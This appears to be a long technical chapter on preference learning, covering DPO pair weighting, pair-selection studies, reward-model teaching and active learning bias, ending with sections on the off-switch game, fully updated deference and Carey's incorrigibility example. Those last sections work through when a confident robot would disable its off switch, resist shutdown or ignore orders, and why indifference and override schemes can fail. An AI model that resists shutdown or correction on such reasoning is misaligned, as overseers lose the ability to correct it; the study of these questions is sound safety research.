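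### The weight of a pair in DPO

DPO trains a policy to earn a high reward without moving far from the starting model. The best such policy gives each reply a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times e^(r/c), where r is the reward and c is a constant. Solving for r gives the implicit reward described in the previous section, plus a term that is the same for every reply to a prompt and so cancels when two of those replies are compared.

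Write π for the current policy, π₀ for the starting model, A for the preferred reply and B for the rejected one. The margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards:

m = c × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]

According to the Bradley-Terry formula, a person picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)). DPO minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, which is log(1 + e^(−m)). The derivative of this loss with respect to m is −1/(1 + e^m), so each training step moves the network's parameters in the direction

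c × [1/(1 + e^m)] × [∇log π(A) − ∇log π(B)]

where ∇log π(A) is the direction that most increases the log-probability of A. The last bracket makes A more likely and B less likely. The fraction in the middle is the pair's weight. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that a version without the weight could make the language model degenerate.

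The margin is measured against the starting model, so all implicit rewards begin at zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5 at the first step, regardless of the starting model's prior knowledge. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, which resembles Bayesian redundancy, but this resemblance is misleading early in training.

Some alternatives to DPO leave out the starting model and use the policy's own log-probabilities for the margin. The table compares the two at the first step, with c = 1:

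| Chance that the starting model writes A, relative to B | Weight in DPO | Weight without a starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 55 times as likely | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| Equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One 55th as likely | 0.5 | 0.982 |

In the right-hand column, pairs the model already gets right carry less weight, as they would for a Bayesian learner. DPO doesn't give them less weight until training has changed the policy.

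### A prior over texts

In DPO, the starting model acts as a prior over what to write. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) gives such a Bayesian reading, in which the preference data encode the information needed to turn the starting model into the target policy.

Suppose a starting model writes summary A 90% of the time and summary B 10% of the time, and people prefer A in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of one point. DPO with c = 1 trains the policy until the margin is 1. This multiplies the odds of A by e, from 9 to 1 to about 24 to 1, so the policy writes A 96% of the time. If the 90% were a forecast of people's choices, the same data would instead lower it towards 73%. If people were indifferent between the summaries, the policy would continue to write A 90% of the time.

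The same arithmetic can stop training too soon when the starting model favours the rejected reply. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the starting model is 20 times as likely to write the rejected reply as the preferred one. Training reduces that to 2.7 times. The margin is now 2 and the weight has fallen to 0.119, although the policy still favours the rejected reply. Yuan and colleagues found that the starting model favoured the rejected reply in about 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, even when it had already had preference training. To correct this, they treat the starting model as neutral on those pairs, which raises the weight in the example to 0.73. Their method achieved an average relative improvement of 41% over ordinary DPO on tests of instruction following.

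Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, score each pair by subtracting the size of the policy's implicit margin from the size of the reward model's margin. If the reward model separates a pair by four points, the pair scores 4 when the policy's margin is 0, and 0 once the policy's margin has reached 4. So a pair that is obvious to the reward model can still rank near the top if the policy has not learned it yet. Training on the 40% of pairs with the highest scores gave better results than training on pairs selected by either margin alone.

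Since every pair starts with the same weight in DPO, the first steps depend on how much the two replies differ in the network's representation. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that should return the largest number in a list. One wrong program returns the smallest number. Another returns the largest number but never anything below zero, so it fails only when every number is negative. The second mistake is harder to spot, but that program is so similar to the correct one that most of the bracket in the DPO formula cancels out, and the policy gets a weaker push from it than from the blatant mistake.

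### Uncertain pairs and clear pairs

Melikidze and colleagues tested which kind of pair is more useful. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, 30 open-weight models wrote replies, and an ensemble of small networks estimated each reply's score and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selection rule then picked two replies, and a judge model decided which was better. The researchers used these pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table gives the gains over the untrained model on a scale from 0 to 1. The DPO column averages four benchmarks.

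| Pair selected for each prompt | Gain after DPO | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two random replies | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The pair whose result is most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| A probable best and a probable worst reply | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| The pair with the largest gap on optimistic estimates | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| The best and worst of all 30, after judging every reply | +0.111 | +0.318 |
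| A 32-billion-parameter model's reply over a 0.6-billion one's, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for DPO and 0.02 for the reward model as insignificant. For DPO, choosing the most uncertain pairs was therefore clearly worse than choosing at random, while for the reward model the two were about equal. Among the active methods, the two that selected for a large quality gap did best on both.

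Those two methods account for uncertainty as well as the estimated gap, so they do not simply pick the most obvious pairs. One finds the probable best and worst replies by drawing scores at random from the ensemble's plausible values. The other uses the optimistic gap, which is the highest plausible score of one reply minus the lowest plausible score of the other, and so grows with uncertainty. A pair with an estimated gap of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.5 on each score has an optimistic gap of 4, while a pair with no estimated gap and an uncertainty of 1.5 on each score has an optimistic gap of 3.

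The last row is the clearest case of an obvious answer. Nobody compared the replies, because the designers had decided in advance that the larger model's reply would be labelled better. These pairs still gave the highest average gain after DPO, but they were the worst for the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in pairs that always come from the same two models. A reward model trained on them could succeed by recognising which model wrote a reply, and that would be little use on other data.

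They attribute the advantage of large gaps to clearer and less noisy labels, and other evidence supports this. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared three sets of 5,000 pairs. Models trained on pairs with a score gap of at least three points satisfied 83.2% of the constraints in a test, compared with 80.9% for models trained on pairs with a one-point gap. Part of the benefit of an obvious comparison may be that its label is more likely to be correct, since a judge that errs by a point will mislabel many close pairs but hardly any clear ones.

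There are two reasons for caution about the gains from DPO. More than four-fifths of the advantage that the best-and-worst draws had over random pairs came from two of the four benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA. The improvements in mathematics and instruction following were much smaller. The result also depends partly on the training method, because random pairs did remarkably well with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, once there were enough of them.

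The result seems to conflict with the DeepMind study by Asghari and colleagues, in which picking uncertain pairs helped. But the policy in that system also trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring replies, so it learned from wide gaps in score too. That difference doesn't explain why uncertain pairs gave Melikidze and colleagues' reward model no clear advantage. One possible reason is that their ensemble chose pairs to reduce its own uncertainty, but a different reward model learned from those pairs.

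### Learning from two weak replies

The fixed pairing of a large model with a small one comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The hypothesis is that the difference in quality between two replies can be enough to improve a model, even if neither reply is better than what the model already writes.

A small experiment shows the effect in isolation. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model put an average of 5.9 bold section headings in its replies. Geng and colleagues trained it on replies with three or two headings:

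| Training | Headings per reply afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitating replies with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both replies with three headings | 6.1 |

Imitation made the model's outputs more like the examples, while DPO amplified whatever distinguished the preferred example from the rejected one, far beyond its level in either. By the end of DPO training, the model was turning nearly every word into a heading.

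They then applied the idea to general training. Their starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. They trained it to prefer replies from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which averaged 57.5, to replies from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and its score rose to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 dataset, which used much stronger models and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o, raised the starting model's score to 63.0. Even when the preferred replies came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which averaged 45.8, the score rose to 59.3.

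Another test used nearly redundant comparisons. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to prefer its own most likely replies, which it would have written anyway, to those of the 3-billion-parameter version. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own replies lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but a model that learned only from surprising answers should not have gained at all.

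Geng and colleagues also give a proof for a simple classifier. Every model in this setting is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on its alignment a with the true direction, where a = 1 is perfect. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The useful part of the movement is proportional to

(a of the better teacher − a of the worse teacher) × (1 − a² of the student)

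For example, two teachers with alignments of 0.3 and 0.1 are right about 60% and 53% of the time, and a student with an alignment of 0.8 is right 80% of the time. The expression is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, which is positive, so the weaker teachers can improve the stronger student. Their errors also push the student in irrelevant directions, but with many dimensions those directions rarely line up with the student's own errors, so the student improves if training stops before the irrelevant movement builds up. The second factor, 0.36 here, shrinks as the student gets better, so the same pair of teachers helps a strong student less.

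The gap explains only part of the result. Among 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved with the gap until it reached about 0.55 points on a five-point quality scale, then levelled off. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's replies to those of the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made it worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both replies are far better than the student's own, lowering the probability of the rejected one suppresses good behaviour. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) also reports that pairs from a 7-billion- and a 3-billion-parameter search model lowered a stronger student's score by 1.3 points on a question-answering test.

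Other researchers put more emphasis on the preferred reply. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred reply limits what DPO can achieve, and that making the rejected reply worse helps little once the two differ enough. In *AIR* (2025), training on pairs whose preferred reply scored at least 8 out of 10 gave results 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose preferred reply scored 6 or less, with similar score gaps between the two replies. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the preferred reply mattered up to roughly the student's own level and hardly at all beyond it. Their finding would be compatible with *AIR*'s if the low-scoring preferred replies in *AIR* were worse than its student's own, but nobody seems to have checked.

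### Substance or style

An obvious pair might teach the policy only the most obvious difference. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection about safety training. When the preferred replies came from GPT-4o and the rejected ones from the model being trained, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, but the model remained easy to provoke into harmful answers. Pairs in which both replies came from the model being trained, ranked by a reward model, took longer to learn and gave the safest results. Scores on general benchmarks hardly differed.

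Wang and colleagues infer that the model had picked up superficial features of GPT-4o's writing. A simple linear classifier could easily tell the preferred replies from the rejected ones, which supports this. The DPO formula suggests how the loss could collapse so quickly. With c = 0.1, a margin of 4 requires the ratio between the two replies' probabilities to grow by a factor of e^40. Making each of 200 words in the preferred reply about 22% more likely achieves this, so a slight change of style, spread over a whole reply, can make a pair look learned.

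But style can't account for all of the gains. Delta learning raised the Tülu model's score on competition mathematics problems, which have checkable answers, from 31.2 to 42.6. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on pairs of mathematical solutions. They kept the source of the rejected solutions fixed and took the preferred ones from increasingly strong models. Scores in mathematics barely changed, perhaps because the model was already good at it, but scores in science and programming rose steadily.

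Lee and colleagues also built pairs from all four combinations of right and wrong solutions. Each combination improved the model's mathematics score, from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when a wrong solution was preferred to a right one. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. Some of the gain may also come from further training on mathematical text and have little to do with the preference. Geng and colleagues found in control experiments that reversing the preference did harm, which counts against this explanation for general training.

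Cai and colleagues tried to isolate what a bad reply contributes. They trained Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming problems, always using a verified solution as the preferred reply and varying only the rejected one. At every size, wrong programs from smaller models worked better than the trained model's own. For the 14-billion-parameter model, replacing its own failures with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised the success rate from 59.7% to 63.3%.

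Gibberish of the same length is an even more obvious loser, but for the three larger students it added almost nothing to training on the correct solutions alone. Wrong programs written for a different problem beat gibberish by up to 1.28 percentage points. Shuffling the contents of those programs left only the vocabulary of code, yet they still beat gibberish by up to 0.73 points. An obvious pair is therefore useful only if its replies differ in ways that matter for the task. Part of the benefit also seems to come from surface features, since the shuffled programs contain no coherent mistake for the student to learn from.

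### One reward model and two policies

When a separate reward model is trained on the comparisons, the policy learns only from that model's scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues show that one policy can learn quickly from the same scores while another learns hardly anything from them.

How much a policy learns from a reward model depends on the variance of the scores over the replies the policy is likely to write. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to reply X and 0 to everything else. For a policy that writes X half the time, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and training soon makes X more common. For a policy that writes X once in 1,000 replies, the variance is about 0.001, and the policy has almost nothing to learn from because nearly all its replies get the same score. A reward model that instead gave 1 to another good reply, Y, might work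 for the second policy but not the first.

Razin and colleagues prove that as the variance of the reward model's scores shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −⅓. All else equal, the lower bound on that time is about six times as high for the second policy as for the first. The result applies however accurate the reward model is, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the distances between them.

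They confirmed this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using one strong reward model as the true reward. They made a perfectly accurate copy of it that kept every ranking but squeezed the scores closer together. Policies trained with the copy improved more slowly than policies trained with reward models that ranked only about 60–66% of the policy's own replies correctly. During the first couple of passes through the data, one of these imperfect models worked better than the true reward. Accuracy still mattered over longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under an imperfect model and could start to fall. In a test with four public reward models, the one that worked best varied from one policy to another.

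A comparison that a reward model already ranks correctly could therefore still be useful if training on it spreads out the scores of replies the policy often writes. Counting the pairs the reward model gets wrong would not measure this benefit.

### Too easy and too hard

How difficult an example should be also depends on how much data there is, as two 2022 papers on classification found. *Beyond neural scaling laws* analysed a simple classifier that can keep only part of its training data. The classifier should keep easy examples, far from the boundary between the classes, when data are scarce, and hard ones near the boundary when data are abundant. In *Active Learning on a Budget*, Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall found the same reversal in choosing which images to label, with typical images best for a small budget and unrepresentative ones best for a large budget. With ten well-chosen typical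 images and a method that also learns from unlabelled ones, a classifier reached 93.2% accuracy on a standard ten-class test.

A learner with few examples has not yet found roughly where the boundary lies, and borderline cases are a poor guide to it. The preference results loosely fit this pattern. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 of the wide-gap pairs that Melikidze and colleagues chose beat 60,000 random ones. Random pairs did well with IPO and SimPO, but only in large numbers.

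The model's capacity matters as well. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the difficulty of a preference pair by training a model with DPO on half the data and calculating its loss on the other half. Different models learned 300 test pairs in much the same order, whichever training set was used, so difficulty seems to be largely a property of the pair. Leaving out the hardest pairs improved all four models tested, with win rates on AlpacaEval 2 that were 9–16% higher than with ordinary DPO.

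The DPO weight helps explain why hard pairs can do damage. The loss on a pair is −log(1 − weight), so a pair with a high loss also has a high weight. If training on other pairs leaves a pair with a loss of 2.3, its weight is 0.9, and it strongly affects the policy's update even though the policy may be unable to learn it. Wrong labels don't seem to fully explain the decline, since Gao and colleagues found that flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs didn't prevent it. Changing the learning rate didn't prevent it either.

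Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. When the researchers sorted the data from easy to hard, performance peaked after 64% of the pairs for a 3-billion-parameter model and after 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. These percentages are approximate because they come from curves fitted to ten runs per model, with a reward model as the evaluator.

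## What goes wrong when a learner expects to gain nothing by asking?

A learner calculates information gain and decision value from its own beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, the comparison it most needs can look redundant.

Suppose the travel assistant has loaded another customer's booking history by mistake, and concludes with 99.9% confidence that the traveller values an hour at less than $40. The traveller actually values it at $55 and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The assistant expects to gain 0.0025 bits from asking whether an hour is worth more than $40, while the novice would expect 0.531. The assistant would pay at most 2 cents to learn the truth before a booking with a $40 surcharge for saving an hour, although its mistake costs the traveller $15 each time.

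A few answers would usually be enough to correct the assistant. Each yes multiplies the odds that the hour is worth more than $40 by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds start at 1 to 999, so four yeses in a row bring them to 6,561 to 999, a probability of 87%. Because this traveller says yes nine times in ten, the probability the assistant assigns would pass 50% after five answers on average.

| Probability the learner gives the truth | Expected gain from one question | Agreeing answers needed to pass 50% |
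|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.531 bits | 1 |
| 5% | 0.115 bits | 2 |
| 1% | 0.025 bits | 3 |
| 0.1% | 0.0025 bits | 4 |
| 0 | 0 bits | No number is enough |

At the low end of the table, the learner's expected gain falls in proportion to the probability it assigns to the truth, but the evidence it needs grows only with the logarithm of the odds against the truth. A confidently wrong learner may therefore need only a few answers to correct itself, yet expect to gain almost nothing by asking for them.

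The zero in the last row usually arises because the model leaves out a possibility. Designers seldom enter it on purpose. If a learner considers only $5, $15, $25 and $35, it expects a no to the $40 question whichever amount is right, so it treats every yes as a slip. Even a hundred yeses in a row would change nothing, while answers to questions about lower surcharges would make it increasingly certain of $35.

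### Demonstrations that neglect something

Demonstrations can save a robot many comparisons, but they can also mislead it about whatever the person wasn't attending to. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may concentrate on avoiding a laptop and let the arm pass close to a bystander. The robot could conclude that people don't mind an arm passing that close.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu have the robot correct its belief before it asks anything. The robot sorts the task's features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. It detects neglect from how the features vary across the demonstrations and uses a language model to identify the irrelevant ones. It summarises what it learned from the demonstrations as a bell curve over the reward weights, then adjusts it. It keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, holds the irrelevant weights near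 zero, and replaces its estimates for the neglected features with a flat belief.

The Gaussian formula from earlier shows why this changes the questions. If the demonstrations leave the robot 98% sure of an answer about the bystander, with a variance of 0.04 on the reward difference, the expected gain from asking is 0.0006 bits. If the prediction is 50% and the variance is 4, the expected gain is 0.5 bits. The same rule for choosing questions now picks movements that differ in how close they come to the bystander. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on it.

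The researchers simulated a robot arm in two scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a utensil near a stove. Each scene had four features that mattered and four distractors, and the ten demonstrations neglected one or two of the four that mattered. The researchers scored the robot by the true reward of the movements it ranked highest. Averaged over 20 combinations of neglected features, the corrected belief did 13.0% better than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and the direction the utensil pointed.

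One control method corrected only the irrelevant features. It helped less, so much of the benefit came from discarding the misleading evidence about the neglected features. Another control kept the original belief but directed its questions at the neglected features. It also learned more slowly than the corrected version, presumably because the early answers went toward undoing the false belief.

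When the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discarded good information and started out worse than a robot with the correct diagnosis. It stayed behind until the person's answers had replaced that information. Directing the person's attention could also make the robot perform worse. With one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers showed how the person felt about that feature but not how to balance it against the others.

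Twelve people then answered comparisons in the coffee scene, with and without the corrected belief, and with and without the explanation. Each change alone improved the learned reward by about the same amount, and both together improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations lowered participants' workload ratings from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, but participants did not clearly prefer them. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature relative to the others. The researchers gave the robot the true list of neglected features, so the result shows how much a correct diagnosis helps but not how often a robot would make one.

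The learned rewards also guided a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stand-in for a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the standard method still took the knife closer to it after ten questions than the corrected method did. When the demonstrations had neglected only the blade's direction, the two methods behaved similarly, partly because the available movements varied so much in direction that almost any set of questions would cover it.

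### Choosing questions with the wrong model

The remedy above works only if the neglected feature is on the robot's list. A learner can also have every relevant feature and be wrong about how those features affect the reward.

A traveller might want compensation for a layover equal, in dollars, to the square of its length in hours: $1 for one hour, $25 for five and $100 for ten. The assistant assumes that the amount rises in a straight line. To estimate that line as precisely as possible, it asks only about layovers of zero and ten hours. It arrives at $10 an hour and predicts $50 for a five-hour layover, twice the true figure. If it had asked about lengths at random, it would have arrived at $10 an hour minus a fixed $16.67, and predicted $33. The average squared error over all lengths is six times as large with the chosen questions as with the random ones. More answers don't help, because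 the assistant keeps asking about zero and ten hours, where its line fits perfectly.

This effect is known as active learning bias. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, found it in a simulation of preference learning. Their learner chose gambles from a set of 200 and asked simulated people whether they would take them. It assumed that people follow expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice. When the simulated people did follow it, choosing questions by information gain worked faster than choosing at random. When they followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real decisions better, the learner predicted their choices less accurately than one that asked at random. The loss in accuracy tended to grow as the assumed model got further from the true one.

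A learner that chooses its own questions relies on its model twice, to collect the data and to interpret them. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, separate the consequences by comparing the learner's prediction with the truth and with the best prediction its model could ever make:

(prediction − truth)² = (best − truth)² + (prediction − best)² + 2 × (best − truth) × (prediction − best)

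where each term is an average over the cases the learner will face. No data can reduce the first term, because it comes from the model's shape. The second depends on which questions the learner asks. In the layover example, the first term makes up one sixth of the error, the second makes up the other five sixths, and the third is zero. In more complex models, the third term can be negative, so that the two errors partly cancel.

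Tang and colleagues multiply a question's information gain by a factor that favours questions resembling the cases the learner will face. When they fitted a straight line to curved data, this method beat choosing questions by information gain alone or at random. A second version, which also tries to make the two errors cancel, did best in all three of their tests. In two of those tests, its questions resembled the future cases less than any other method's, so representative questions cannot fully explain its results.

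It is unclear how far this applies to large reward models. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) reports that the bias can hurt models with few parameters, such as linear regression, but can help neural networks by reducing overfitting. But Rainforth and colleagues warn of occasional catastrophic failures in which a learner gets stuck asking nearly the same question. They say this happens because a Bayesian learner measures uncertainty within its model but not whether the model itself is right.

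One response is to score questions pessimistically. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats the choice of an experiment as a game against an opponent who may alter both the prior and the model of the answers, within a fixed limit. The learner picks the experiment with the best worst-case gain, which protects it from questions that only look informative. This doesn't prevent the assistant's mistake of dismissing a useful question as redundant, because the worst-case gain can't exceed the gain under the learner's own model.

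### Checks on a confident learner

The learner in the layover example would see no errors in its own data, so it needs some questions that it did not choose. Sloman and colleagues recommend mixing in exploratory ones. A simple way to do this is to draw a share of the comparisons at random from the situations the system will face. If 10 of every 100 comparisons are random and the fault affects 20% of situations, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten involves the fault. If the fault affects only 5% of situations, the chance is 40%. Rare faults therefore need a larger random share or a deliberate search.

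The learner should also count how often its predictions are wrong. If it predicts the answers to 20 random comparisons with 90% confidence each, it should expect two errors. Six or more would occur only about 1% of the time if that confidence were justified. The assistant with the wrong booking history would be wrong about 18 times if it asked the $40 question 20 times.

Surprising answers may also mean that the person is careless. The learner can test for this with comparisons whose answer doesn't depend on anyone's values, such as a choice between identical flights at different prices. If a traveller gets those right but keeps contradicting the assistant's predictions on other questions, the assistant probably has a false belief about what the traveller wants.

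A wider prior makes such beliefs easier to correct. *Optimal experimental design* describes extending the model as the natural remedy for a wrong one, though nobody can list every possibility. A simpler substitute is to add a catch-all hypothesis that the learner's list is wrong. Suppose the learner that considers only $5 to $35 assigns 1% probability to a catch-all under which either answer is equally likely. Each yes to the $40 question now multiplies the odds of the catch-all by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and three in a row raise its probability to 56%. The learner can then tell that it needs a longer list, though not what an hour is worth.

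Assuming noisier answers is a more mixed remedy. In Sloman and colleagues' simulations of straight-line models, assuming far more noise than there was removed the bias almost entirely, mainly by making the predictions less confident and hardly at all by changing the questions. But a learner that discounts all answers is slower to accept a correction. If the assistant assumes the traveller errs 25% of the time instead of 10%, each yes only triples the odds, and the assistant needs seven yeses in a row instead of four. Assuming extra noise helps most from the start, before the learner has built up false confidence.

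### The off-switch game

Whether a machine would let people switch it off can depend on the same calculation. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot with a possible action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, a rational person lets it proceed when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. So

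gain from deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the decision value of a question, with the person's choice as the answer, and so it is never negative.

The table gives the gain when the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with a mean of 1. In the last column, the person also makes the wrong choice 10% of the time.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain if the person never errs | Gain if the person errs 10% of the time |
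|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 0.216 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | −0.033 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | −0.097 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | −0.1 |

At a standard deviation of 0.5, a delay penalty of 0.01 is enough to make waiting a net loss. If the person can err, a confident robot expects to do better by disabling its off switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off in a more forgiving model, where people err mostly when little is at stake. They prove that if the robot's belief about the action's value U has mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring equals σ² times the average rate at which the person's chance of permitting the action rises with U, minus |μ| times the chance that the person overrules the robot. A robot is therefore sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery already has the information it needs to act, and the toddler's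 use of an off switch would add almost none.

In the researchers' simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it defer more but accomplish less, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

Other work shows how much the result depends on its assumptions. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that a robot might not value learning, or might be unsure that it would learn people's actual preferences. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot of this kind will shut down when it should, but only under several conditions, including that the robot knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

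### Fully updated deference

The robot's reason to defer disappears as it learns, and a capable robot could foresee this. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, bases an objection on this. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn only through the switch. A robot with other ways to learn can avoid shutdown, find out what people want, and then act.

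Suppose the robot believes that people want either X or Y, with equal odds, and that it could pursue either one better than they could:

| What the robot does | Value if people want X | Value if people want Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues X | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Divides its effort | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Accepts shutdown and leaves people to act | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns which they want, then acts | 9 | 9 | 9 |

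Uncertainty leads the robot to accept shutdown, but adding the last row makes it resist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility as a limitation of their model.

If people want X or Y, the robot's resistance also works out well for them. Resisting is dangerous if they want something else, to which the robot assigns zero probability. The robot is then like the learner that had never considered $55, and it will treat their attempts to stop it as evidence about X and Y.

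Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange about this objection between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had raised it. Russell replies that the example requires a robot to be certain of something false, and that a sensibly broad prior would never allow this. He adds that if continuing to observe people might do harm, a robot that was unsure whether they would permit it would ask first. Even if the robot's final estimate of human values were 0.1% off, he says, people would probably still be much better off than if they had acted alone.

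Yudkowsky answers that a robot can stop asking while it is still uncertain. It stops when it expects the drawbacks of gathering more evidence to outweigh the benefits, and its best guess at that point could still be disastrous. A robot that foresees this moment has a reason to protect itself now. Yudkowsky also makes a much stronger claim, that every rule anyone knows how to write would end in a disastrous guess, but the exchange doesn't establish it.

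The arithmetic in this section supports Yudkowsky on the narrower point, since the stopping rule depends only on what the learner expects. But Russell is right that the harm comes from the prior. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. Both are discussing a machine with an explicit belief about human values. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to build one with deep learning, while Russell thinks future systems may combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program.

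### Accepting correction without expecting to learn

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small error can defeat the argument for deference. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general setting of the off-switch game, a robot serves a person whose reward function it has to infer. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, so the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

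The faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, which looks better in both cases, so it takes that action whatever the person says. The person's orders may still carry a good deal of information about θ, but they have no decision value. When θ is 1, which happens in 5% of games, the true result is −50. These games lower the average result by 2.5, while all the other cases together add at most 1.45. Adding an off switch that the robot is free to ignore doesn't help, since shutdown is worth 0 and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from the risky action.

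Suppose instead that the designers hard-code the robot to obey the switch. The person can then order the safe action and press the switch if the robot disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. This fails if the robot can avoid situations where the switch works, and a faulty robot would have strong reason to avoid them.

Designers could try to remove that reason. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists two approaches that don't depend on uncertainty about human wishes. In the first, called indifference, designers adjust the reward so that the robot expects the same amount whether or not it is shut down. In the second, called ignorance, the robot plans as if it will never be shut down, so it doesn't try to prevent a shutdown. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the first approach should produce a robot that wants to keep the switch working but doesn't want to make anyone press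 it or stop them from pressing it.

Carey found the simple versions fragile. A large reward for shutting down makes even a healthy robot switch itself off. If the reward for shutdown instead equals what the robot would have expected to receive after reaching the switch, a tiny penalty for going around the switch stops the robot from doing so, but it will go around for a tiny benefit. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more general negative result for agents that simply maximise expected reward. In its setting, shutdown earns nothing, some catastrophic states earn a little, and tampering with the reward earns more than anything else.

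Carey also describes a fault that tracking surprises would miss. A robot follows orders for a trial period and gains its independence if it has predicted them accurately. But its model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, so it predicts every order correctly, gains its independence, and then carries out the bad one. Carey therefore wants the override to sit in a small, separate module that engineers can verify, and that works even if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions are all wrong. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not build one.

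An override of this kind can make outcomes worse when the person makes mistakes. Suppose a robot is certain its action is worth 1, and the person errs 10% of the time. If the robot is right, compulsory deference loses 0.1 on average. If the robot is wrong and the action is really worth −50, deference prevents the harm nine times in ten, which avoids an average loss of 45. The override is therefore worthwhile if the robot is wrong in this way more than about once in every 450 times it is certain. The robot can't reach this conclusion itself, because it puts the chance that it is wrong at zero.
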